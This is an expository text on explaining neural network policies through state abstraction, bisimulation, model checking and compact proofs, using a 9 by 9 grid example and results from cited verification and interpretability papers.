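# State abstraction, symmetry and modularity as routes to short explanations of neural network policies

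## Policies, decision processes and abstract models

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the program may meet. The rule is now usually a neural network, a function with a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the actions earn reward. The network returns an action for any input of the right format, including inputs that nobody has examined. Researchers study state abstraction, symmetry and modularity to find out whether all of this behaviour has a short description that a person could read or a program could check.

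### A grid with a display

In a simple example, an agent (a program or robot that acts) moves on a 9 by 9 grid with the goal in the centre cell. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. If it tries to move through the walls around the edge, it stays in place. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that it begins on the goal cell and 0 for any other step. A display next to the grid shows one of ten pictures at each step, each with probability 1/10 whatever the agent does. The agent sees both the picture and its own position, so a full description of the situation consists of a column, a row and a picture. With 81 cells and ten pictures, there are 810 possible situations.

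The example policy moves the agent horizontally to the goal's column, then vertically to the goal, where it stays. With columns and rows numbered from 1 to 9, starting at the bottom left, the goal is at (5, 5), and an agent at (2, 3) goes three cells right and two cells up. Suppose that a neural network computes this policy and that its owner has only the weights. Although the policy can be stated in one sentence, nothing in the weights resembles that sentence.

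Merging states would combine the ten situations that differ only in their picture into one. Using symmetry would let us derive the right half of the grid from the left half by swapping the actions left and right. Splitting the network into parts would separate whatever handles the horizontal distance to the goal from whatever handles the vertical distance.

All of this assumes that the picture has no effect on the action, which is true by definition for the policy as stated. For a trained network, it is a guess about 810 inputs, and the network may well react to picture seven in a part of the grid it rarely visited during training.

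### Decision processes, policies and value

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by six ingredients:

- a set S of states, here the 810 situations;
- a set A of actions, here five;
- a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
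- a reward function R(s, a, s′);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1;
- a probability for each state of being the first one.

In the grid, moving right from (2, 3) always leads to (3, 3), but the next picture is random, so T assigns probability 1/10 to each of the ten states that pair cell (3, 3) with a picture.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many real inputs are not Markov. For example, a single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A common fix is to give the network the last few frames together, which brings the input closer to a Markov state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes this as frame stacking.

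A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. If each state has an action with probability 1, the policy is deterministic, and π(s) stands for that action. A typical network for a small task has one numerical output per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output.

To compare policies, reinforcement learning adds up rewards with later ones counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. It satisfies an equation that ties each state to its successors:

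V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all actions a and all next states s′. In the grid the equation is easy to solve by hand. On the goal the example policy earns 1 at every step, so the value there is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). From a cell d moves away the same stream of rewards starts d steps later, which gives γᵈ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the goal is worth 10 and a corner, eight moves off, about 4.3. With γ = 0.99 the figures are 100 and about 92, so the delay hardly matters.

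A policy's value measures how well it performs, but policies with the same value can take different actions. A policy that moves vertically first and then horizontally has the same value in all 810 states as one that moves horizontally first, but the two take different actions whenever the agent is in neither the goal's row nor its column. Someone who knows only that a network performs perfectly on this task cannot tell which of the two policies it computes, or whether it computes a mixture that depends on the picture.

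### Behaviour belongs to the network and the environment together

Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain: a process in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states. This is the induced Markov chain of the policy. Its transition probabilities are

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a.

When a policy chooses actions at random, the resulting Markov chain combines the randomness of the environment with that of the policy (*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2025). For a deterministic policy, the sum over actions has one term, T(s′ | s, π(s)). *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes how the software tool COOL-MC builds such a chain from a network. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network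 to get an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for every new state until none are left. The chain therefore excludes states that the policy never reaches.

Only one of the formula's two factors comes from the network, so the agent's behaviour can change while the network stays the same. For example, if we put a pane of glass between cells (3, 3) and (4, 3) of the grid, the agent that starts at (2, 3) takes one step, meets the glass and pushes against it forever. The network's weights and its outputs for all 810 inputs are unchanged. Behaviour also depends on how the network is connected to the environment. When a network picks an action that is not available in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, and a description of the weights alone would not include this rule.

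Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use the same distinction to classify methods. A step-wise check tests whether the network can choose a bad action for some input in a given region, and it needs no model of the environment. A multi-step check tests whether the agent can ever end up in a bad state, and it analyzes the network and environment together. A policy can pass the step-wise check at every step and still fail the multi-step check, because small errors add up over a long run.

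In Gross's experiments, large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, without training. In one run, a round of edits raised to 98.4% the share of test states in which the network chose an optimal action, but the edited policy broke a safety requirement about fuel reserves. The few states where a policy goes wrong may be the ones that matter, and counting agreements state by state does not reveal this.

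Small changes in the environment's probabilities can have a surprisingly large effect on how often the best policy succeeds. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a children's board game in which the players roll a die and pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With a fair die, the best possible play wins with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face may instead lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, the best play wins with probability 0.80 when the die favours the players and 0.43 when it disfavours them.

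### Why a list will not do

A table with 810 rows could completely describe the policy for the grid, but such tables grow quickly because each additional bit in the description of a state doubles the number of states. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, gives an example from computer hardware. Ten one-bit memory cells have 1,024 states, a manageable number, while a 64-kilobyte processor cache has about 2 to the power 512,000. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or roughly 10²³⁶. For text, Gross defines a language model as a function on all finite strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), of which there are infinitely many. Even if prompts are limited to exactly 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them.

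Nearly all of these inputs are noise that no camera or user would ever produce, which is why COOL-MC visits only reachable states. For a camera, though, nobody has a list of the reachable images, so a test on a million of them covers only a sample.

A list can also be feasible and still explain very little. The board game has 22,469 states in Volk and colleagues' model, and their software returns an optimal policy as one entry per state. When they compressed this list into a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, the tree had 15 layers, which they call "not particularly helpful". They then supplied better questions, such as whether one kind of fruit has the most pieces left, and had a program search for any good policy with a small decision tree. Within a minute it found one that amounts to picking from the fullest fruit tree. This rule is short, but it describes a new policy,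 chosen because it was easy to describe. The owner of an existing network can't choose a policy this way without replacing the network.

### Abstract models

The alternative to a list is a smaller model in which one state stands for many. Abel gives the example of a hiker returning to camp. A full description of the hiker's situation would include every tree, the clouds and the exact position of each foot, but a map with six places (three stretches of wood, the bridge, the camp and so on) may be enough to get back.

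A state abstraction is a function φ that sends each state s to an abstract state φ(s), with many states usually going to the same one. When the raw input is an image or a text, something has to compute φ from it, and that something, the state map, is often a neural network in its own right. The abstract states together with transitions between them form the abstract model. To obtain those transitions Abel averages. Every original state s gets a weight w(s), the weights within each abstract state add up to 1, and the probability of going from abstract state u to abstract state u′ under action a is

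Σ w(s) · T(s′ | s, a), summed over all s in u and all s′ in u′.

Rewards get a similar average.

Two choices of φ in the grid show when averaging is harmless. The first drops the picture and keeps the cell. The ten states that share a cell all move to the same next cell under any given action and earn the same reward, so the average is over equal numbers and the weights make no difference. The second keeps only the column. The model still predicts sideways moves correctly, but the goal's column contains the goal and eight ordinary cells, so with equal weights the model assigns every step there a reward of 1/9, which is wrong for all nine cells. The example policy also can't be expressed using only the column, because in the goal's column it moves up, down or not at all depending on the row, which φ discards. Bisimulation gives the exact conditions under which states can be merged without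 these problems.

This kind of damage is sometimes acceptable. In Abel's example, an agent in a wide hallway with the exit at the far end can forget its sideways position and still walk straight out. Abel is interested in learning, where an abstraction is good if some policy that earns high reward can still be expressed in it. An explanation must instead reproduce what one particular network does, including its foolish actions, so an abstraction that hides a network's odd reaction to picture seven may be useless for explaining the network even if it is excellent for learning the task.

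### Model checking in outline

A small model is useful partly because a computer can examine all of it. Katoen's *Concepts, Algorithms, and Tools for Model Checking* defines model checking as systematically checking whether a property, stated in a suitable logic, holds for a finite-state model of a system. The logic can express statements about time, such as "the agent never collides before it reaches the goal". If the property fails, the checker can produce a counterexample, a run of the system that violates it, which Clarke's *Model Checking* describes as extremely useful for finding obscure errors. For probabilistic models, such as induced Markov chains, a probabilistic model checker also computes the probability that the property holds. It uses the whole chain rather than estimating from simulated runs, though the answer carries a small numerical tolerance. The model has to be finite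 because the search is exhaustive. The program follows transitions until it finds no new states, so it may never stop if one of the variables is an unbounded counter.

In the grid, one might ask whether the agent reaches the goal within eight steps from every state. A model checker would confirm this for the example policy after checking 810 states. Once the glass is added, it would instead return the run in which the agent gets stuck at (3, 3). Both results apply to the real system only to the extent that the model matches it.

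A finite model can still be too large to manage. Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, subtitled a talk on it "My 27-year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem", and concedes that the explosion is inevitable in the worst case. Many systems are far from the worst case. When Volk and colleagues used their model checker, Storm, to merge all states of the board game that behave alike, the number of states fell by 95% and the model's behaviour did not change.

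## What makes an explanation short and complete

To apply the grid's one-sentence rule (go to the goal's column, then to the goal) to a trained network, someone has to turn the network's raw input into a column and a row, and then check whether the network follows the rule. The effort of explaining a policy therefore depends on the size of the abstract model, the size of the state map, and the work of checking that the two together agree with the network.

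### How an explanation can look shorter than it is

Any network that picks one of the five moves in the grid, even a badly trained one, can be explained with five abstract states, one for each move. The agent goes left in the state "left", right in the state "right", and so on, and the state map runs the network to see which move it picks. This explanation has five lines and agrees with the network on all 810 inputs, but it is worthless because the state map contains the whole network. Someone who counted only abstract states would still prefer it to the explanation that drops the picture and keeps the 81 cells.

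A short explanation can also take a lot of computation to check. Dropping the picture is a very short state map, and the sentence about columns is a very short rule, but confirming that the picture never matters takes 810 runs of the network. If the display showed arbitrary black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels instead of ten fixed pictures, the explanation would be just as short, but the same check would take roughly 10²³⁸ runs. Checking it with fewer runs would require some fact about the weights.

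In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list three measures of simplicity that can rank the same explanations differently: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that counting entities gives very simple and very complex objects equal weight, which is why the five-state explanation scores well. Length in bits avoids this problem as long as the state map is counted, but it also depends on what the reader already knows, since the word "column" takes few bits only for someone who has the concept.

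Powerful maps cause the same problem in research on real networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A map translates the network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce) into the algorithm's variables. The experimenter overwrites one variable with the value it has for a different input and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

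They also trained such maps on language models that had to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. A flexible enough map reached 100% agreement with the chosen algorithm even when the model's weights were random and it could not do the task. Maps restricted to linear functions came close to perfect agreement only on the fully trained model. Restricting the map therefore helps, though *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features. More flexible maps increase this risk and can, for example, make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

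### Four grades of agreement

Write π̂ for the rule that picks an action in each abstract state, so that for a state s the explanation predicts the action π̂(φ(s)). "The explanation agrees with the network" can then mean four different things:

- Agreement on sampled inputs: the prediction was right for, say, 98% of the inputs that someone tried.
- Agreement on average: if inputs come from a known distribution, the prediction is right with probability at least b, counting inputs that nobody tried.
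- Agreement within a bound: for every input in some set, the network's numerical outputs differ from the explanation's by at most δ.
- Agreement on every input: π̂(φ(s)) = π(s) for all s.

Suppose the grid network follows the rule except in one corner when picture seven is showing. The rule's fidelity, the share of cases in which explanation and policy agree, is 809 out of 810, or 99.9%. A test on 100 random inputs would have an 88% chance of missing the exception. Even a proof that average agreement is at least 99.8% would not rule out the exception.

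*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses an example to distinguish seeing that outputs agree from having a reason why they agree. A crude argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, but a hundred tested inputs all give 1. Someone who trusts samples would estimate the average at 1. An estimator that relies only on known structure should return 100/2ⁿ, because the structure gives no reason to think that the tested inputs are typical of the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation, which the estimator needs before it can give the right answer.

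A bound on output error can sometimes determine which action the network takes. If each of the explanation's scores is within δ of the network's, and its best action leads the runner-up by more than 2δ, the network must choose the same action. When the top two actions nearly tie, even a small δ can be too large to determine the choice. Exact agreement on every input verifies only the network's actions. The abstract model's transitions also depend on the environment, so they need a separate check.

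*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measures how far apart tested and proved agreement can be in language models. Researchers often read a model's internals through a stand-in, a second network that reproduces the numbers in one layer using a few active features, each with a readable label. In one stand-in for GPT-2, a small language model, replacing one word with a synonym greatly changed which twenty features were strongest. At the worst layer, the overlap between the sets before and after the change was 0.27, where 1 means identical sets.

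A verifier then computed a δ that holds for every point in a region containing the synonym versions of a sentence. Training the stand-in with this check in mind shrank the proved δ by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee only two or three of the twenty strongest features. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changes after 21% of the single-synonym swaps. The guarantee also covers only one layer, in the neighbourhood of one sentence.

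### What a person can follow and what a program can check

A deterministic abstract model with ten states and five actions has 50 transitions. A person can draw it on one page, trace a run through it and notice a strange transition without looking for it. With ten thousand states, the model has 50,000 transitions. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 139 hours, and the reader would hardly remember the first ones by the end. A model checker can handle a model of this size, since the board game that Volk and colleagues analysed has more than twice as many states, but it checks only the properties that someone has thought to specify.

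The smaller model can be harder to check. Suppose one of its ten states is labeled "near an obstacle", and a large vision network decides which camera images belong there. The reader can understand the label without knowing what the vision network does. The model with ten thousand states might use a state map that just rounds two sensor readings, and a program may be able to verify all of it.

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use. It expects that a full explanation of a network may be as large as the network and as hard for people to read. Suppose a detector flags a network's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately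 takes about three million. ARC also had to rule out explanations that simply contain the answer to the one question asked, a trick much like the five-state explanation. It therefore requires the same explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure understanding by the length of a proof. (Jason Gross, the first author, is not the Gross of the COOL-MC experiments.) This makes it hard to leave computation uncounted, because the proof starts from the raw weights and has to compute everything it uses.

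Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks began from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. In the main experiments K is 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. An attention mechanism gives each of the four numbers a weight, and raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network then copies the number with the most weight, which is usually the largest.

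Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program is sound, meaning that for any weights it never returns a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running the program on one particular network, and the length of this record is roughly the number of arithmetic operations. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof, but the bound is vacuous because it rules nothing out. At the other extreme, a program can try all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long.

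Most of the 102 proof strategies lie in between. The "cubic" proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on all the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on sequences that mix more numbers. The number of such triples grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64), regardless of sequence length. "Sub-cubic" proofs cannot check every triple, so they use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, treat all sufficiently small numbers together, and assume the worst about whatever this leaves out.

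| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Proved accuracy, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Proved accuracy, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | too long to run |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

For K = 20 the cubic proof ran in under two minutes, while trying every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Understanding a network can therefore replace an infeasible amount of testing, but the guarantee is weaker. At K = 4 the cubic proof leaves nearly 800,000 inputs uncertified, although a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Since a short rule gives the correct answer, the proved accuracy is also a proved level of average agreement between the network and the description "it outputs the largest number". Among proofs of similar length, the accuracy bound tended to be tighter for networks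 whose attention was closer to the simple pattern, so a loose bound can point to a gap in the explanation.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. When a proof separates out the main patterns in each matrix, the remainders look like noise. In the network they examined most closely, multiplying out the four remainders shows that they change the comparison between two numbers by at most 1.85. That multiplication takes too much computation for the shortest proofs, which have to bound each matrix separately and assume that the errors reinforce one another at every step. With one measure of matrix size that is quick to compute, this gives a bound of 2,732, almost 1,500 times too large. A cleverer method lowers the bound to 97, and one that takes more computation lowers it to 5.67. The errors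 mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59 (the remainder after division by 59). Earlier researchers had described the middle layer by listing its outputs for every input, which compresses nothing. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, so that the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

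∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Here φ is an angle, k is one of a few frequencies, c is a candidate answer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of the rectangles to get a non-vacuous guarantee for the layer on all inputs, using computation proportional to the number of weights.

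*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, its lower bound on accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks. Their own explanation includes a symmetry that the networks had learned without anyone building it in. The symmetry makes a single run enough to check an idealised version of the network, and a separate calculation bounds the difference between that version and the real one. This proof gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and took a third of the time needed to try every input. Wu and colleagues caution that a vacuous bound, such as 0%, is weak evidence against an explanation, because the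 proof's estimates may have been too loose.

People wrote all of these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a trained dictionary that describes all of a network's layers with one list of features. If layer l can stretch a difference by a factor of at most K_l, and the dictionary adds a new error e_l there, the total error obeys

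ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + e_l.

If each layer can triple an error, an initial error could grow 59,049-fold over ten layers. The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative for single layers of one type but too loose to be informative for the whole network.

One response is to drop worst-case assumptions. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running it, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. So far it works for networks with random weights, and the paper names trained networks as the next step. The estimate is not a guarantee, so it can't rule out a rare bad action. Full explanations of trained networks are still limited to tiny ones. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks for simple tasks, the largest network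 that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not managed to explain one with 432 parameters, partly because nobody has dealt with the approximation errors.

### The argument in four premises

The case for explaining policies through their structure rests on four premises:

1. The task or the policy has a small abstract model.
2. Training finds a network that respects it.
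3. The state map is itself short or checkable.
4. Agreement can be established for every input.

If all four hold, the policy has a short and complete explanation.

A policy may have no small abstract model. If a policy's actions in the grid came from 810 rolls of a five-sided die, writing them down would take about 1,900 bits, and almost no such list has a much shorter description. A policy for a messy real task could contain many useful exceptions that can't be compressed much either.

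A small model of the task does not explain a network that solves the task in a different way. All of Wu and colleagues' networks solved their task essentially perfectly, but 45 of the 100 departed from the proposed mechanism, for example because some of the required combinations of neurons were missing. An explanation of the task would have described these networks' answers correctly but not how they produced them. If the task were too large to test exhaustively, it would also be hard to tell whether the answers were right on every input.

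If the state map is neither short nor checkable, the difficulty of explaining the policy has only moved into the map. For example, a ten-state diagram may describe a robot's behaviour while a vision network with a hundred million weights decides which state the robot is in. An unusual image can then put the robot in the wrong state, and nobody could predict this from the diagram.

If an explanation does not match the policy on every input, it is a summary with unknown exceptions. It may still predict ordinary behaviour very well, but it cannot show that the policy never takes a certain action, and someone who wants the policy to fail can search for the exceptions.

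## Merging states exactly: state abstraction and bisimulation

The first of the four premises is that the task or the policy has a small abstract model. Its minimum size depends on what it has to preserve. A model that predicts every reward under every action needs more states than one that only reproduces a single network's choices.

### What an abstraction can preserve

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe a ladder of five kinds of abstraction that the three of them had set out in 2006. Most of the ladder relies on action values. Q^π(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards, and Q*(s, a) is the same quantity for an optimal policy. From strictest to loosest, two states may share an abstract state only if they agree on:

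- the model, meaning the reward and the probability of moving to each abstract state, for every action;
- Q^π(s, a) for every policy and every action;
- Q*(s, a) for every action;
- an optimal action and its value;
- an optimal action.

States that can be merged under one of these conditions can also be merged under the looser ones, so loosening the condition never increases the number of abstract states. In the grid, preserving the model leaves 81 abstract states. Preserving Q* leaves 65, because cells such as (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same optimal action values. Both cells are three moves from the goal, and in both a move right or up brings the agent closer. Preserving an optimal action and its value leaves 25, and preserving only an optimal action leaves five.

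If an abstraction preserves at least an optimal action and its value, planning in the abstract model produces a policy that is optimal in the original task. Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, also reaches an optimal policy with any of the three strictest kinds of abstraction. If the abstraction preserves only an optimal action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the agent explores in a fixed way, but the policy derived from them is still optimal.

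An abstraction that preserves only the optimal action can mislead both methods. Walsh and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves around a small grid and can also change a colour and a counter. Preserving Q* requires the colour and both coordinates, preserving the best action and its value requires both coordinates, and preserving the best action alone requires only the horizontal coordinate. The last abstraction is the smallest and can still represent the best policy, but a planner that uses its averaged model finds a worse one.

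Someone explaining a trained network already has a policy, so the loosest condition for merging states is that the network takes the same action in each of them, whether or not that action is optimal.

### Bisimulation

A state abstraction preserves the model exactly when it respects a bisimulation. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) traces bisimulation to work by Milner and Park around 1980 on systems without probabilities. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems, and Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards in 2003.

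An equivalence relation on the states of an MDP is a bisimulation if any two related states s and t satisfy, for every action a and every equivalence class C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and T(C | s, a) = T(C | t, a).

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s, and T(C | s, a) is the probability of reaching a state in C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. Bisimilar states lead to the same classes with the same probabilities, though not necessarily to the same states. Any sequence of actions therefore produces the same rewards with the same probabilities from both.

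This is the condition under which the weights w(s) in the abstract model make no difference.

In the grid, the ten states that share a cell are bisimilar, so dropping the picture does no harm. No two cells are bisimilar, because if you take a shortest route from one to the goal and make the same moves from the other, you end up somewhere else. Merging bisimilar states therefore removes the picture and keeps all 81 cells.

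A network that reacts to picture seven can still take different actions in bisimilar states. If it does, no policy on the 81 abstract states reproduces it.

### Finding the classes by splitting

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the classes by starting with blocks that are too large and splitting them:

1. Put all states with the same reward for every action into one block.
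2. Look for a block C whose states have different probabilities of moving into some block B under some action.
3. Split C into the largest pieces within which that probability is constant.
4. Repeat until no such block remains.

Every split is necessary, because no bisimulation that respects the starting blocks can relate two states in a block that have different probabilities of reaching B. The order of the splits therefore doesn't affect the result, and there is exactly one coarsest such bisimulation.

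In the grid, step 1 gives a block with the ten goal states and a block with the other 800. Under the action right, only the ten states at (4, 5) move into the goal block, so they split off. The actions left, up and down split off (6, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 6) in the same way. Each new block then causes further splits. For example, the action right moves (3, 5) into (4, 5), which separates (3, 5) from the remaining cells. The splitting spreads outwards until every cell has its own block, which takes 79 splits, from two blocks to 81. States that differ only in their picture stay in the same block, because all ten states of a cell have the same probability of entering any block.

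The starting blocks can also separate states that have the same rewards. Suppose someone wants to check that the agent never enters a certain cell, but the reward function doesn't penalize entering it. If the starting blocks are based only on rewards, the algorithm might merge that cell with another. Giving the cell its own starting block prevents this.

Once the splitting stops, the blocks become the states of a smaller MDP. Dean and Givan prove that an exact solution of the smaller MDP gives an exact solution of the original.

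### Bisimulation relative to one policy

An explanation of a trained network only has to cover the actions that the network takes. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, give the corresponding relation, which Castro had introduced a year earlier. Two related states must satisfy, for every class C,

Σ π(a | s) · R(s, a) = Σ π(a | t) · R(t, a) and P(C | s) = P(C | t),

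where the sums run over all actions and P gives the probabilities in the policy's induced Markov chain.

For the example policy in the grid, this leaves nine classes, one for each distance to the goal from 0 to 8. An agent in any of the 16 cells at distance 5 will be at distance 4 after one step. The model is a line of nine states, and it predicts exactly when the rewards begin. It does not give the agent's action, because cells (3, 5) and (5, 3) are both at distance 2, but the policy goes right from one and up from the other.

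Grouping states by the chosen action has the opposite weakness, because a state's group determines the action but not which group the agent enters next. The five groups are "right" and "left", with 36 cells each, "up" and "down", with four each, and "stay", with only the goal. After a step right, an agent that started at (2, 3) is still in "right", one that started at (4, 3) is in "up", and one that started at (4, 5) is in "stay".

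*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) shows the same failure in a task with five states. From the first state, actions a and b lead to two different states, which the abstraction merges. If the agent then takes a, it earns 0 if its first action was a and 1 if it was b, and the next state also differs. The merged state is therefore no longer Markov, since predicting the outcome requires the agent's history. The two first actions look equally good in the averaged model, so a planner that uses it can choose badly.

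| Grouping | Abstract states, 9 by 9 grid | Abstract states, 101 by 101 grid | Gives the policy's action | Predicts the next abstract state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | 81 | 10,201 | yes | yes |
| Bisimulation relative to the policy | 9 | 101 | no | yes |
| Same chosen action | 5 | 5 | yes | no |

A model that gives the action and also predicts the next abstract state determines the policy's whole future sequence of actions. From (2, 3), that sequence is three moves right, two up, then staying put, and no other cell has the same sequence. Such a model therefore needs 81 states for this policy. Dean and Givan construct it by changing the task so that any action the policy would not take leaves the agent where it is, then minimising as before. The one-sentence rule is much shorter than a table with 81 rows because it treats columns and rows separately, which merging states cannot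 express.

The groupings also differ in how they treat exceptions. Suppose a network follows the example policy except at (1, 1), where it stays put whenever picture seven is showing. Policy-relative bisimulation adds a tenth class for this state, since the agent loses a step there. The grouping by action still has five groups, because the state moves from "right" to "stay", so the exception appears only in the state map.

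### Merging states that nearly agree

Exact agreement is rare in tasks with measured quantities, so a natural relaxation is to merge states that differ by at most some ε. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, computed how much value an agent can lose if it follows the best policy of the resulting abstract model. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, the loss from any state is at most

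2ε / (1 − γ)².

If instead their rewards, and their probabilities of moving to each abstract state, are within ε, the loss is at most

2ε · (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states.

With γ = 0.95, the discount factor in their experiments, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so a bound on the loss is informative only if it is below 20. The first bound is 800ε, which is 8 at ε = 0.01 and reaches 20 at ε = 0.025. For a task with 810 states, the second bound is about 12.3 million times ε, so it is informative only if merged states agree to within about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

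The number of states enters the second bound because many small differences in probability can add up. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* constructs a task in which each probability differs by at most ε, but the merged model's best policy can lose a lot of value however small ε is. If the sum of the differences over all abstract states is at most ε instead, the loss is at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible return. With γ = 0.95 this is again 800ε, regardless of the number of states.

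Abel and colleagues also measured the actual loss in small tasks, merging states with similar optimal action values. In one task, a taxi picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. Little changed up to about ε = 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025, the number of states fell with no loss in performance, but beyond that performance dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the task's single source of reward, because the agent earns nothing once the abstraction discards something it needs to reach the goal. They had to solve each task completely before building these abstractions, so the merging saved no planning.

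All of these bounds concern reward, and policies with the same value can still act differently. In the grid, the horizontal-first and vertical-first policies choose different actions in 64 of the 81 cells. A value-loss bound can justify an abstraction for someone who wants a good policy, but it provides almost no evidence about what a particular network does.

### How hard it is to find the smallest abstraction

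If the task is given as a complete table of states and transitions, finding the smallest exact model is easy. The number of splits grows in proportion to the number of final blocks, and the number of checks grows with the square of that number. Even-Dar and Mansour, citing the 2003 version of the algorithm by Givan, Dean and Greig, report that the whole computation takes polynomial time, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size.

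Large tasks rarely come with such a table. People usually describe a task with 100 yes-or-no variables by how each variable depends on the others. For such descriptions, Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest exact partition is NP-hard, even if that partition has a short description, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. The hard part is keeping the logical formula for each block in its simplest form. An algorithm that never simplifies the formulas can run in time polynomial in the size of its output, but the output may be needlessly long.

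The problem is easier if an abstraction may only drop whole variables, as when we drop the picture from the grid. There is again a unique coarsest abstraction, and each split takes polynomial time, but the restriction can leave more states than necessary. Dean and Givan give an example with three variables, A, B and C, in which the agent earns a reward whenever A is true. C is irrelevant, and dropping it reduces eight states to four. B matters only when A is false, so the unrestricted method also merges the two states in which A is true, leaving three.

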